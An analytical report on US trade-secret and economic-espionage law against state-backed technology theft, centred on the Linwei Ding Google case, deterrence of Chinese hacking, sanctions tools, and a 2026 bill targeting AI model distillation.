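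Even a good standard would have to bind everyone who holds the model's weights, not only the developer, because a thief will look for the least secure copy. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply to whoever trained the model. But many developers run their models in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and some give copies to customers. In 2024, a customer's employee leaked one of Mistral's models.

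Reporting is the easiest of these duties to defend. Telling the government within 72 hours that someone had taken its weights would be a small burden for an honest developer, and officials could then warn other companies while the attackers were still active. American AI law would currently let a developer keep the theft of its best model secret unless someone was injured as a result.

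## How trade-secret and economic-espionage law works against state-backed theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 applies to the thief, whereas laws on model security apply to the company that holds the model. The Act is broad enough to cover model weights, chip designs and research methods, since all of them can be trade secrets. Prosecutors have more trouble arresting the people responsible and proving that the theft was connected to a foreign state.

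The former Google engineer Linwei Ding is now convicted only of ordinary trade-secret theft, because in August 2026 the judge threw out the half of the verdict that concerned the Chinese state. The full verdict had seemed to show that trade-secret and economic-espionage law could reach both ordinary theft and theft tied to a foreign state.

### Two offences with different elements

The act creates two crimes, ordinary theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Both cover stealing a secret, copying or sending it without permission, and receiving it knowing it was stolen, as well as attempts and conspiracies to do these things. The crimes differ mainly in what the thief must have intended or known.

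| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would gain | Anyone except the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Irrelevant |
| Link to trade | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | None needed |
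| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million, or three times the secret's value | $10 million, or three times the secret's value |

Where there are two figures for a fine, the higher one applies, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

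Economic espionage replaces two elements of trade-secret theft, economic gain and harm to the owner, with benefit to a foreign state. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for California and other western states, lists this benefit as the first element. The beneficiary can be an "instrumentality", which means any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A state university or state-owned factory can qualify.

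Ding asked the court in 2025 to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he held that the law does not require such involvement and that a thief can be guilty without handing the secrets over. He also read "benefit" to include a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage.

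Prosecutors can therefore win without proving that a state directed the theft, but they need evidence of the defendant's state of mind. That can be hard to prove, because someone who steals for a Chinese startup may not have been thinking about the Chinese government at all.

### What Ding copied and what he did with it

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that lets its data centres run AI on thousands of chips at once. The job gave him lawful access to designs for the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that connects them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded this material to a personal account from May 21, 2022 until May 2, 2023.

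He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. According to trial testimony reported by The Wire China, this removed the authors' names and folder details that Google's monitoring software checked for. The software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, so a few hundred unremarkable PDFs didn't stand out.

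He took 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors based their case on 105 of them, which described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around other companies' chips, and a network card that moves data between machines. They sorted the secrets into seven categories, none of which was a model's weights.

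Ding's first Chinese venture was with a private company, a Beijing startup called Rongshu. In May 2022, the month of his first uploads, he had a video call with its chairman, Yuan Ye, who offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. In August Yuan asked whether what Ding knew about Google's internal library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once someone had left the job. His answer fairly summarized a difficult distinction in trade-secret law, but he had already copied hundreds of the documents.

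He spent that winter in China helping Rongshu look for investors, left the company in April 2023 and set up his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan proposed to make software that would turn thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a startup incubator in Beijing, accepted him. Prosecutors said he had invented an email address for a Google vice-president and used it to give himself a reference. Before the incubator's planned phone call to the vice-president, he downloaded a program that disguises voices.

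State bodies appear in the case only from autumn 2023. Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus's founder. He also met officials from a government development zone in Chongqing and signed a cooperation agreement with a university in Sichuan. In December he applied to a government talent programme, which rewards people for bringing expertise to China. In his application, he promised to help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

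Google nearly missed all this. An investigator questioned Ding by video on December 8 about some newer uploads, and closed the case after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge at the California office. Google learned about Zhisuan three weeks later from an outsider's tip. It referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents searched Ding's house the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

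### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each category of secret. To link the theft to a state, prosecutors argued at trial that Ding had meant to help two government-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

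On August 20, Chhabria acquitted him of the seven espionage counts. Reuters reports that the judge found enough evidence for the seven theft counts, so those convictions stand.

Chhabria's reasoning was largely about dates. A thief must have the required intent at the time of the crime. The espionage counts covered June 2022 to April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from September to December 2023. At a hearing in June, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from Ding's actions in September or October.

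The judge also doubted that the later contacts proved much. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing tied Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government, or showed that Ding meant to give an official the secrets. The judge thought Ding had merely developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". This is a little hard to reconcile with his 2025 ruling that the law doesn't require disclosure, and that plans to serve government customers were enough to bring the charge. He may have meant only that an intended handover would have been good evidence, and that there was no sign of one.

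Prosecutors argued that the jury could infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. He courted state bodies in late 2023, so he may well have planned to do so when he copied the files, perhaps as early as May 2022. Prosecutors also relied on his download of the stolen files from his personal account to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was certainly looking for state partners. Chhabria answered that Ding had already stolen those files, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

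The backwards inference looks weak for 2022, when Ding was negotiating a salary with a private company and Zhisuan did not exist. It is somewhat stronger for spring 2023, when he and Yuan were seeking millions of dollars for a supercomputing platform and state-owned companies would have been obvious customers. Even for that period, the inference falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Prosecutors might have avoided the problem with different charges. The act also punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a stolen secret, and Ding still had the files while courting Lingang. The indictment accused him of possession, but only up to April 2023. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial. A later date would not have guaranteed a conviction, because a court might refuse to punish a thief separately for keeping what he stole. Still, the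 ruling may change how prosecutors draft charges more than it narrows the law.

Judges rarely overturn a guilty verdict in this way, because they must find that no rational jury could have reached it. Chhabria himself called the case a "rare criminal trial" of this kind (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Poor planning makes it less likely that a foreign service was managing the thief.

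### The sentence and the appeal

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. The one-day difference could matter a good deal to him because immigration law treats a theft offence as an "aggravated felony" if the sentence is at least a year, which leaves a non-citizen few ways to avoid deportation.

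The theft charge can lead to a much longer sentence even without an espionage count. In Los Angeles, the Department of Justice obtained a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of theft. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the stolen technology included sensors for detecting missile launches.

Ding was appealing his conviction as of October 19, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government may also appeal. American prosecutors normally can't challenge an acquittal, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that they can when it follows a guilty verdict. An appeals court could then restore the jury's decision without a new trial. There appears to be no public report that prosecutors have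 appealed.

The State Department could also impose sanctions, which didn't require it to prove to a jury what Ding had intended in April 2023. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities under a law on significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports the department's explanation that Ding had promoted Zhisuan's ability to replicate Google's infrastructure in China.

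### When prosecutors have proved a state link

Ding's case looks different beside others in which prosecutors charged economic espionage for China.

| Defendant | Technology and owner | Connection to the Chinese state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun | Jet-engine fan blades (GE Aviation) | Officer of the Ministry of State Security | Convicted in 2021; 20 years |
| Walter Liew | White pigment (DuPont) | Contracts with state-owned companies | Convicted in 2014; 15 years |
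| Hao Zhang | Radio filters for phones (Avago and Skyworks) | Joint venture with a state university | Convicted in 2020; 18 months |
| Fujian Jinhua | Memory chips (Micron) | State-owned company | Acquitted in 2024 |
| Pangang Group | White pigment (DuPont) | State-owned company | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2026 |
| Linwei Ding | AI data centres (Google) | Sought state-owned partners after the theft | Acquitted of espionage in 2026 |

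Hao Zhang's case is the closest comparison to Ding's, because Zhang was also an engineer who wanted to start a business in China. He worked at Skyworks, an American chip company, and his friend Wei Pang worked at its competitor Avago. They looked for a Chinese university that would help them make filters, and officials from Tianjin University flew to San Jose to meet them in 2008, while both men still had their American jobs. Prosecutors could therefore show that Zhang had a state partner in mind while he had access to the secrets, which they couldn't show for Ding. Zhang was still sentenced to only 18 months in prison.

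Walter Liew, a California engineer, had even clearer ties. According to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors said he recruited DuPont employees and sold the company's process to the Pangang companies under contracts worth about $28 million. A contract records the customer's name and the date, which is what the espionage charge requires.

The case against Xu is the only one here in which an intelligence officer stood trial. He used a false name to invite a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in Nanjing in 2017, and later asked him for more detailed information. By then the FBI had found out, and the engineer was cooperating. Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and arranged to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. Belgium extradited him to the United States that October.

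Investigators could read Xu's messages to a man who was secretly working with them, and Xu's phones and online backups supplied more evidence. Prosecutors charged Xu only with attempts and conspiracies, so they didn't have to prove that any particular secret had reached China. GE had also been able to control what Xu saw.

Xu had been sentenced to 20 years and had spent a little over six and a half in custody when President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in which Beijing released three Americans. The prosecution removed a capable officer from the field and exposed his methods, but China could get him back because it had prisoners to trade.

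Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, was state-owned, so its link to the state was hardly in doubt. Prosecutors accused it of conspiring with the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC to steal secrets from Micron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate. Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, nevertheless acquitted Jinhua. Her written order gave no real reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*, but she probably acquitted because prosecutors could not show that Jinhua itself had joined in the theft.

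In the successful cases, the evidence of a state link dated from the time of the theft and came from dealings with a particular state body. The law works best against people who keep written records of working for the state. An intelligence service that wanted to protect its agents could avoid creating such evidence by letting a private company do the hiring and taking the results later. The engineer might then believe that only the company would benefit.

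### Suspects and evidence that stay in China

China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so American prosecutors mostly have to wait for a suspect to travel. They charged Hao Zhang and five others, and arrested him in 2015 when he landed in Los Angeles for a conference. The other five were in China. American courts can't begin a criminal trial if the defendant has never appeared, so a case may stop at the indictment, as with the Chinese military officers whom prosecutors charged with hacking in 2014.

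A court can try a company without arresting anyone, though it can't send the company to prison. Even getting to trial took years in the Pangang case. The rules required prosecutors to deliver a summons to the company in the United States, and the court repeatedly ruled that handing it to an American affiliate was not enough. A 2016 change to the federal rules, prompted partly by this case, made it easier to serve foreign companies. Pangang then claimed immunity and lost that argument twice on appeal.

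The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later, prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charges permanently, without giving a reason. The alleged scheme had started in the 1990s, and Sidley suggests that events so old and so far away were very hard to prove. If so, the years of delay helped the defendants considerably, even though they lost most of the legal arguments.

Evidence is also hard to get. A 2018 Chinese law forbids people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigations without the government's approval, which Beijing is unlikely to grant for a case about its own spying. Prosecutors had Ding's messages with colleagues in China because he had used devices that the FBI could seize in California, and they would have had much less evidence if he had caught his flight.

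### Companies that would rather not testify

A company that reports a theft may end up explaining the stolen technology in public. Prosecutors must prove that the information was secret and valuable, and the defence can challenge this for each document. Ding's lawyers told the jury to require that proof for each of the 105 documents, and called an expert who thought it implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

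The act lets judges seal evidence, and prosecutors can describe secrets in general terms, as they did with Google's. But a judge can't easily seal embarrassing evidence about the owner's security, because the owner has to show in court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Google's staff had to explain how their systems missed a year of uploads. A former Pentagon official told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". A smaller company, or one about to sell shares, might quietly dismiss the employee instead.

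Charges of attempt or conspiracy reduce this problem. Appeals courts have held that prosecutors can prove either without showing that the information was a trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. This is useful in a sting operation like the one against Xu, but less so when a company discovers a theft months later.

### Suing a foreign state

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets the owner of a trade secret sue the thief in federal court. A civil claim requires a lower standard of proof than a prosecution, and the owner doesn't have to persuade the Justice Department to act. In 2020 a Chicago jury in such a suit awarded Motorola about $765 million against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, although the courts later reduced the amount.

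Trade-secret and economic-espionage laws rarely work against a state, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign governments from civil suits in American courts. An exception for commercial activity covers a government that buys or sells like a business, but courts have refused to apply it to spying. The American fundraiser Elliott Broidy sued Qatar for, among other things, allegedly hacking his emails and taking trade secrets. A federal appeals court held in *Broidy v. Qatar* (2020) that covert hacking was not commercial activity, so Qatar was immune.

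Another exception covers wrongs committed in the United States, but in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017) a different appeals court held that the whole wrong must take place there. Ethiopia had allegedly put spyware on a computer in Maryland while planning and controlling the operation from abroad. On that reasoning, an AI developer couldn't use this exception to sue China for copying its weights from an office in Beijing.

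State-owned companies have less protection. The immunity law covers a company only if the foreign state directly owns most of it, while the Economic Espionage Act also applies to companies the state controls or sponsors. Pangang was close enough to the Chinese government to be charged under the Act, but not to have immunity. The appeals court added in 2025 that state ownership and control don't create immunity by themselves. Pangang went free, but prosecutors can use both rulings against other companies.

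### Who investigates

In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from acquiring sensitive technology (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought 25 cases, including Ding's, or roughly one a month nationwide. Many of them concerned smuggling or sanctions. The government later disbanded the strike force.

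The FBI's counterintelligence squads, which investigate foreign spies, have also reportedly had vacancies. The FBI denies this, and outsiders have no good way to check. In November 2026, with Silicon Valley's spying cases in the news, the Justice Department announced a new task force, which has no track record yet.

Staffing affects how quickly the FBI can act, and speed made a large difference early in Ding's case. The FBI had two days between Google's referral and Ding's flight, and used one of them to get a warrant and search his home. A squad with too few agents might have arrived after he had left. Staffing probably matters even more before a theft, when agents can warn a company or turn an approached employee into a cooperating witness, as they did with the GE engineer. More staff would not have fixed the main weakness in the espionage charges against Ding, which was a gap in the evidence.

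### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's last big campaign against Chinese technology theft, the China Initiative, still affects how people view these cases. It began in November 2018 and was meant to prioritize economic espionage and other threats to national security, but many of its cases concerned other conduct. Prosecutors charged university scientists with fraud or false statements for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions, often without alleging that they had stolen anything.

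Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, became the best-known example. Prosecutors argued that he had defrauded NASA by hiding his work with a Chinese university. At his trial, which ended without a verdict, an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. A few months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor.

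Critics said the department was pursuing people who had at worst made administrative mistakes, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service. They also accused it of racial profiling. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

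The department argued that hidden ties mattered even without theft, because they were part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research. Its defenders add that Chinese talent programmes focus on people of Chinese origin, so one would expect many such defendants. That explains part of the imbalance, but not why the department took weak disclosure cases to court, and the programmes' focus is a poor reason to suspect an individual.

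The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said a review had found that genuine security concerns, not prejudice, had driven the cases. But he accepted that grouping them under China's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. This distrust matters because the FBI depends on engineers to report suspicious approaches, and an engineer born in China may hesitate to contact an agency that might investigate them instead.

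Ding's case raised the same worry, although it began after the initiative had ended and involved a real theft. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's complaint that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Prosecutors may have been keener to charge Ding because of the China connection, but that wouldn't make him innocent of taking Google's files.

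## Whether penalties deter a state from stealing technology

American prosecutors have convicted few of the people they accuse of stealing technology for China, but the law could still prevent thefts if the risk of punishment puts other people off. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a gamble in which a would-be offender compares the likely gain with the likely punishment. On that view, stealing technology pays when

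*q* × *B* > *C* + *p* × *S*,

where *q* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit, *C* the cost of the attempt, *p* the chance of a penalty and *S* the size of the penalty. Deterrence by punishment tries to increase *p* or *S*. Deterrence by denial tries to reduce *q* or increase *C*, usually through better security.

### One law and three thieves

The numbers below are invented, and they put a money value on things such as years in prison.

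| Thief | *q* | *B* | *C* | *p* | *S* | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer who never leaves China | 50% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 0.1% | $3 million | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Employee in California | 50% | $1.5 million | $10,000 | 20% | $3 million | $750,000 | $610,000 |
| Chinese company that sells abroad | 50% | $400 million | $20 million | 10% | $1 billion | $200 million | $120 million |

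The officer and the employee face the same prison sentence, while the company could lose foreign customers and American suppliers. With these numbers, all three can expect to gain more from theft than they lose.

If Congress doubled every penalty, the employee's expected cost would rise to $1.21 million and the company's to $220 million, so both would do better not to steal. The officer's would rise only to $11,000, still far below his expected gain of $50,000, because he can keep his risk close to zero by staying at home. Lighter sentences weaken deterrence. An employee who has read that Linwei Ding got less than a year may put *S* well below $3 million.

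The officer's agency probably chooses his targets, and an agency can't be imprisoned. If it values a stolen model at $1 billion and can make an attempt for $10 million, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of success is below 1%. Few defences reduce the chance that far, but a developer can also make the attempt more expensive. RAND's security level SL4 should stop attacks that cost up to $10 million, and SL5 should stop most that cost up to $1 billion, the model's full value in this example.

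The company's 10% risk of a penalty is the product of three probabilities. Say there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the theft, a 60% chance that officials can then tie it to the company with evidence they are willing to use, and a one-in-three chance that the government then decides to act. A harsher statute doesn't change any of these probabilities, and a government that fears retaliation is less likely to act.

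The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, so it is only a rough guide to spying. If the finding holds for spying, hiring more FBI agents would deter more theft than raising the maximum sentence.

### The indictments of 2014 and the agreement of 2015

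The best historical test of deterrence began on May 19, 2014, when American prosecutors announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese military hacking unit in Shanghai. The United States had never before charged officers of a foreign state with hacking American companies. The alleged victims were a trade union and five companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. According to the indictment, one officer stole designs for pipes in a nuclear power plant while Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. China accused the United States of making up the facts and withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity. None of the five has stood trial.

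In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking, and on companies that knowingly used the secrets. At the end of August, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington within weeks for a state visit, sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On September 25 the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage, and Obama held back the sanctions.

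In June 2016, the American security company FireEye published the best-known count of what followed. It had tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for the Chinese state. It found that these groups had breached organisations' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. Breaches fell by about 90% over the last two years of that period. But 13 of the groups were still breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

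Official assessments were similar for a while. In May 2017 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that private experts were still finding Chinese hacking, though at volumes "significantly lower" than before the agreement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month prosecutors charged two men with hacking more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Part of that campaign took place while FireEye's count was falling.

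### Why the intrusions fell

The timing partly supports the view that American pressure worked. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, around the time of the indictment, and the steepest drop to the summer of 2015, when sanctions looked likely. Most of the decline came before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain it, but the threats that led to the agreement might.

Xi was also purging corrupt officers from the Chinese military and tightening central control, which presumably made it riskier for military hackers to do private jobs on the side. At the end of 2015 the military moved its hacking units into a new branch called the Strategic Support Force. That reorganisation could have interrupted their work even if the United States had deterred no one. FireEye itself named military and political reform as causes, alongside American action and the public exposure of Chinese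 hacking.

Another possibility is that much of the spying became harder to detect. The Ministry of State Security and its contractors seem to have taken over much of the commercial work from the military, and they were generally better at avoiding detection. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. Its count can also understate the damage from a single break-in. The hackers charged in December 2018 had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems, which let them reach many customers at once.

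These explanations are compatible, and one company's count isn't enough to separate them cleanly. Pressure probably persuaded Beijing to rein in the military's most careless hacking, which had become a diplomatic embarrassment. The threat to sanction companies and spoil Xi's visit seems more likely to have worked than the threat of prison, because it affected people who had something to lose. The indicted officers were safe in China, so fear of prison can't have changed their behavior.

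The return of the hacking suggests that China still wanted foreign technology. In 2018 the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly as a punishment for taking technology, so China had less to gain by keeping its promise. A threat deters only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving well. Still, even a lull in hacking could be valuable in AI, where the United States leads China by a matter of months.

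### What international law forbids

No treaty bans espionage in general, and few governments want such a ban, because nearly all of them spy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by lawyers convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the method might, for instance if it damages a foreign computer system. Governments disagree about whether entering a system without damaging it is unlawful. France says this can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against it.

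Trade law does not provide a deterrent either. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets under their own laws, but no WTO panel appears to have applied it to a government's spying abroad.

A case between Timor-Leste and Australia shows how little a court may be able to do. Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its cabinet room to gain an advantage in oil and gas negotiations. After Australian agents seized documents from one of Timor-Leste's lawyers, the International Court of Justice ordered Australia in 2014 to keep them sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. The court protected Timor-Leste's ability to conduct a legal dispute, but did not rule that espionage was illegal.

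A state that suffers a breach of international law may respond with measures that would otherwise be illegal. If theft by spying is not a breach, the victim can only respond in ways that were already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to trade. The United States can therefore restrict business with a Chinese company without proving that China broke international law, but international law doesn't make the penalty stronger.

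The 2015 promise was political and created no inspectors, court or penalty. Neither did a similar statement by G20 leaders that November. The 2015 promise also covered only hacking meant to give companies a commercial advantage. A government that stole an AI model could say it wanted the model for its army, which might well be true.

Even under a binding rule, the victim would have to attribute the theft to a state. In international law a state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Tacit encouragement, which is roughly what American agencies allege about distillation, usually isn't enough. After files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, American prosecutors said the company sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, and charged Chinese agencies about $10,000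 to $75,000 for each email account it got into. China is more clearly responsible for the hacking it ordered than for stolen data it only bought afterwards.

China denies the accusations. After the 2014 indictment, its Foreign Ministry said the government and military had never taken part in the cyber theft of trade secrets. China also accuses the United States of hypocrisy, with some justification. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three alleged NSA officers as wanted for hacking. Like the five Chinese officers indicted in 2014, they can presumably keep doing their jobs as long as they avoid travelling to the country that accused them.

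American officials reply that their agencies spy on foreign companies for national security but don't pass trade secrets to American firms. The distinction is real, but it is convenient for a country whose companies already lead in chips and AI. Beijing treats technological strength as part of its national security, so it has little reason to accept the distinction.

### Penalties for companies that profit

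A company that sells abroad or needs foreign parts is easier to punish than an intelligence officer. The usual American tool is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Officials can list a company without proving a theft to a jury. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, they need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

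Export restrictions can be a severe penalty. In October 2018, the Commerce Department put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List when the company faced charges over Micron's trade secrets. American suppliers withdrew the engineers who were setting up its machines, and its plans for mass production collapsed. The case shows why companies that rely on American equipment fear the list, and that being listed can ruin a company that prosecutors later fail to convict.

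It did not frighten every rival, however. South Korean prosecutors say that another Chinese memory maker, CXMT, went on to use stolen Samsung technology.

Officials can also act too late. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a November rule that listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and set a "presumption of denial" for their licence applications. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that six of the companies are connected to Megaspeed and that the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. The rule cites a significant risk of chip diversion but no actual case of it. Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months.

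Z.AI is a harder case for supporters of the list. Commerce listed the company in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military. In September 2026 American agencies named it among the six companies accused of distilling American models. The inequality would predict this, because the list can impose almost no extra penalty for distilling on a company that is already on it.

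Evasion is fairly easy too. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, which found that listed Chinese companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce's Affiliates Rule would have automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed firms, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Blocking sanctions go further than the Entity List because they freeze a company's property in American hands and forbid Americans to deal with the company. They also apply automatically to companies it owns. But they have little effect on people who have no assets within reach. In 2020 the European Union imposed an asset freeze and travel ban on two Chinese men over a hacking campaign. American prosecutors had already charged one of them. Neither measure has much effect on a person who keeps his savings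 and takes his holidays in China.

The US International Trade Commission can ban imports of goods that a foreign company made with stolen trade secrets, which takes away the company's US customers. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), an appeals court upheld a ban on Chinese railway wheels even though the theft took place entirely in China. Import bans are therefore promising against stolen chip technology, but they are nearly useless against stolen models because the same court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has no power over goods that arrive only as data.

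Penalties on AI companies can also hurt the Americans who use their products. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), China's open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads, and many American software developers rely on them. Just Security expects Entity List designations to cause only limited disruption, but warns that stronger sanctions would affect both cloud companies and businesses that have built Chinese AI into their work.

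Even strong sanctions might not stop Americans from using models whose weights anyone can download. The main American sanctions statute bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether model weights qualify. A company that gives its weights away earns nothing from the download, so losing American users would cost it little directly.

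Cutting off chips may do more than any threat, though mainly by denying companies computing power. Moonshot AI, one of the six companies, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That loss would slow Moonshot even if it kept distilling. But the effect lasts only as long as Chinese chips are scarce or inferior.

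### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill on penalties for distillation is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it in April. In that version, the process would run as follows:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department identifies foreign companies that have used distillation to extract the abilities of closed American models without permission. It also looks for companies that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
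2. The department names the attackers on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
3. Within 210 days, a committee of officials votes on whether to put offenders, and affiliates with at least 50% common ownership, on the Entity List.
4. The president may freeze offenders' property that is in the United States or in American hands.

Officials wouldn't have to show that the Chinese government ordered anything, but they would have to look for agencies that had helped. They could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its questions, or from its coordinated use of many accounts. One of the accused companies allegedly redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and officials could use that kind of timing as evidence under the bill.

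Supporters think the bill closes a gap in export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies get around the chip restrictions by distilling American models instead of training their own.

But the bill defines an attack very broadly. Creating false accounts would count, and so would breaking terms of service that forbid using one model's answers to train another. In July, the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA reported that critics object to relying on these terms because they are private contracts, which vary between companies and can change often. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, so that it doesn't simply repeat what AI companies allege.

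The bill also counts any foreign company that carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern", wherever it is based. A start-up in Paris that trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers could end up on the same list as a Chinese company with 20,000 fake accounts. Fedasiuk would avoid this by punishing industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He expects stopping the campaigns to slow Chinese progress but not halt it, because Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own.

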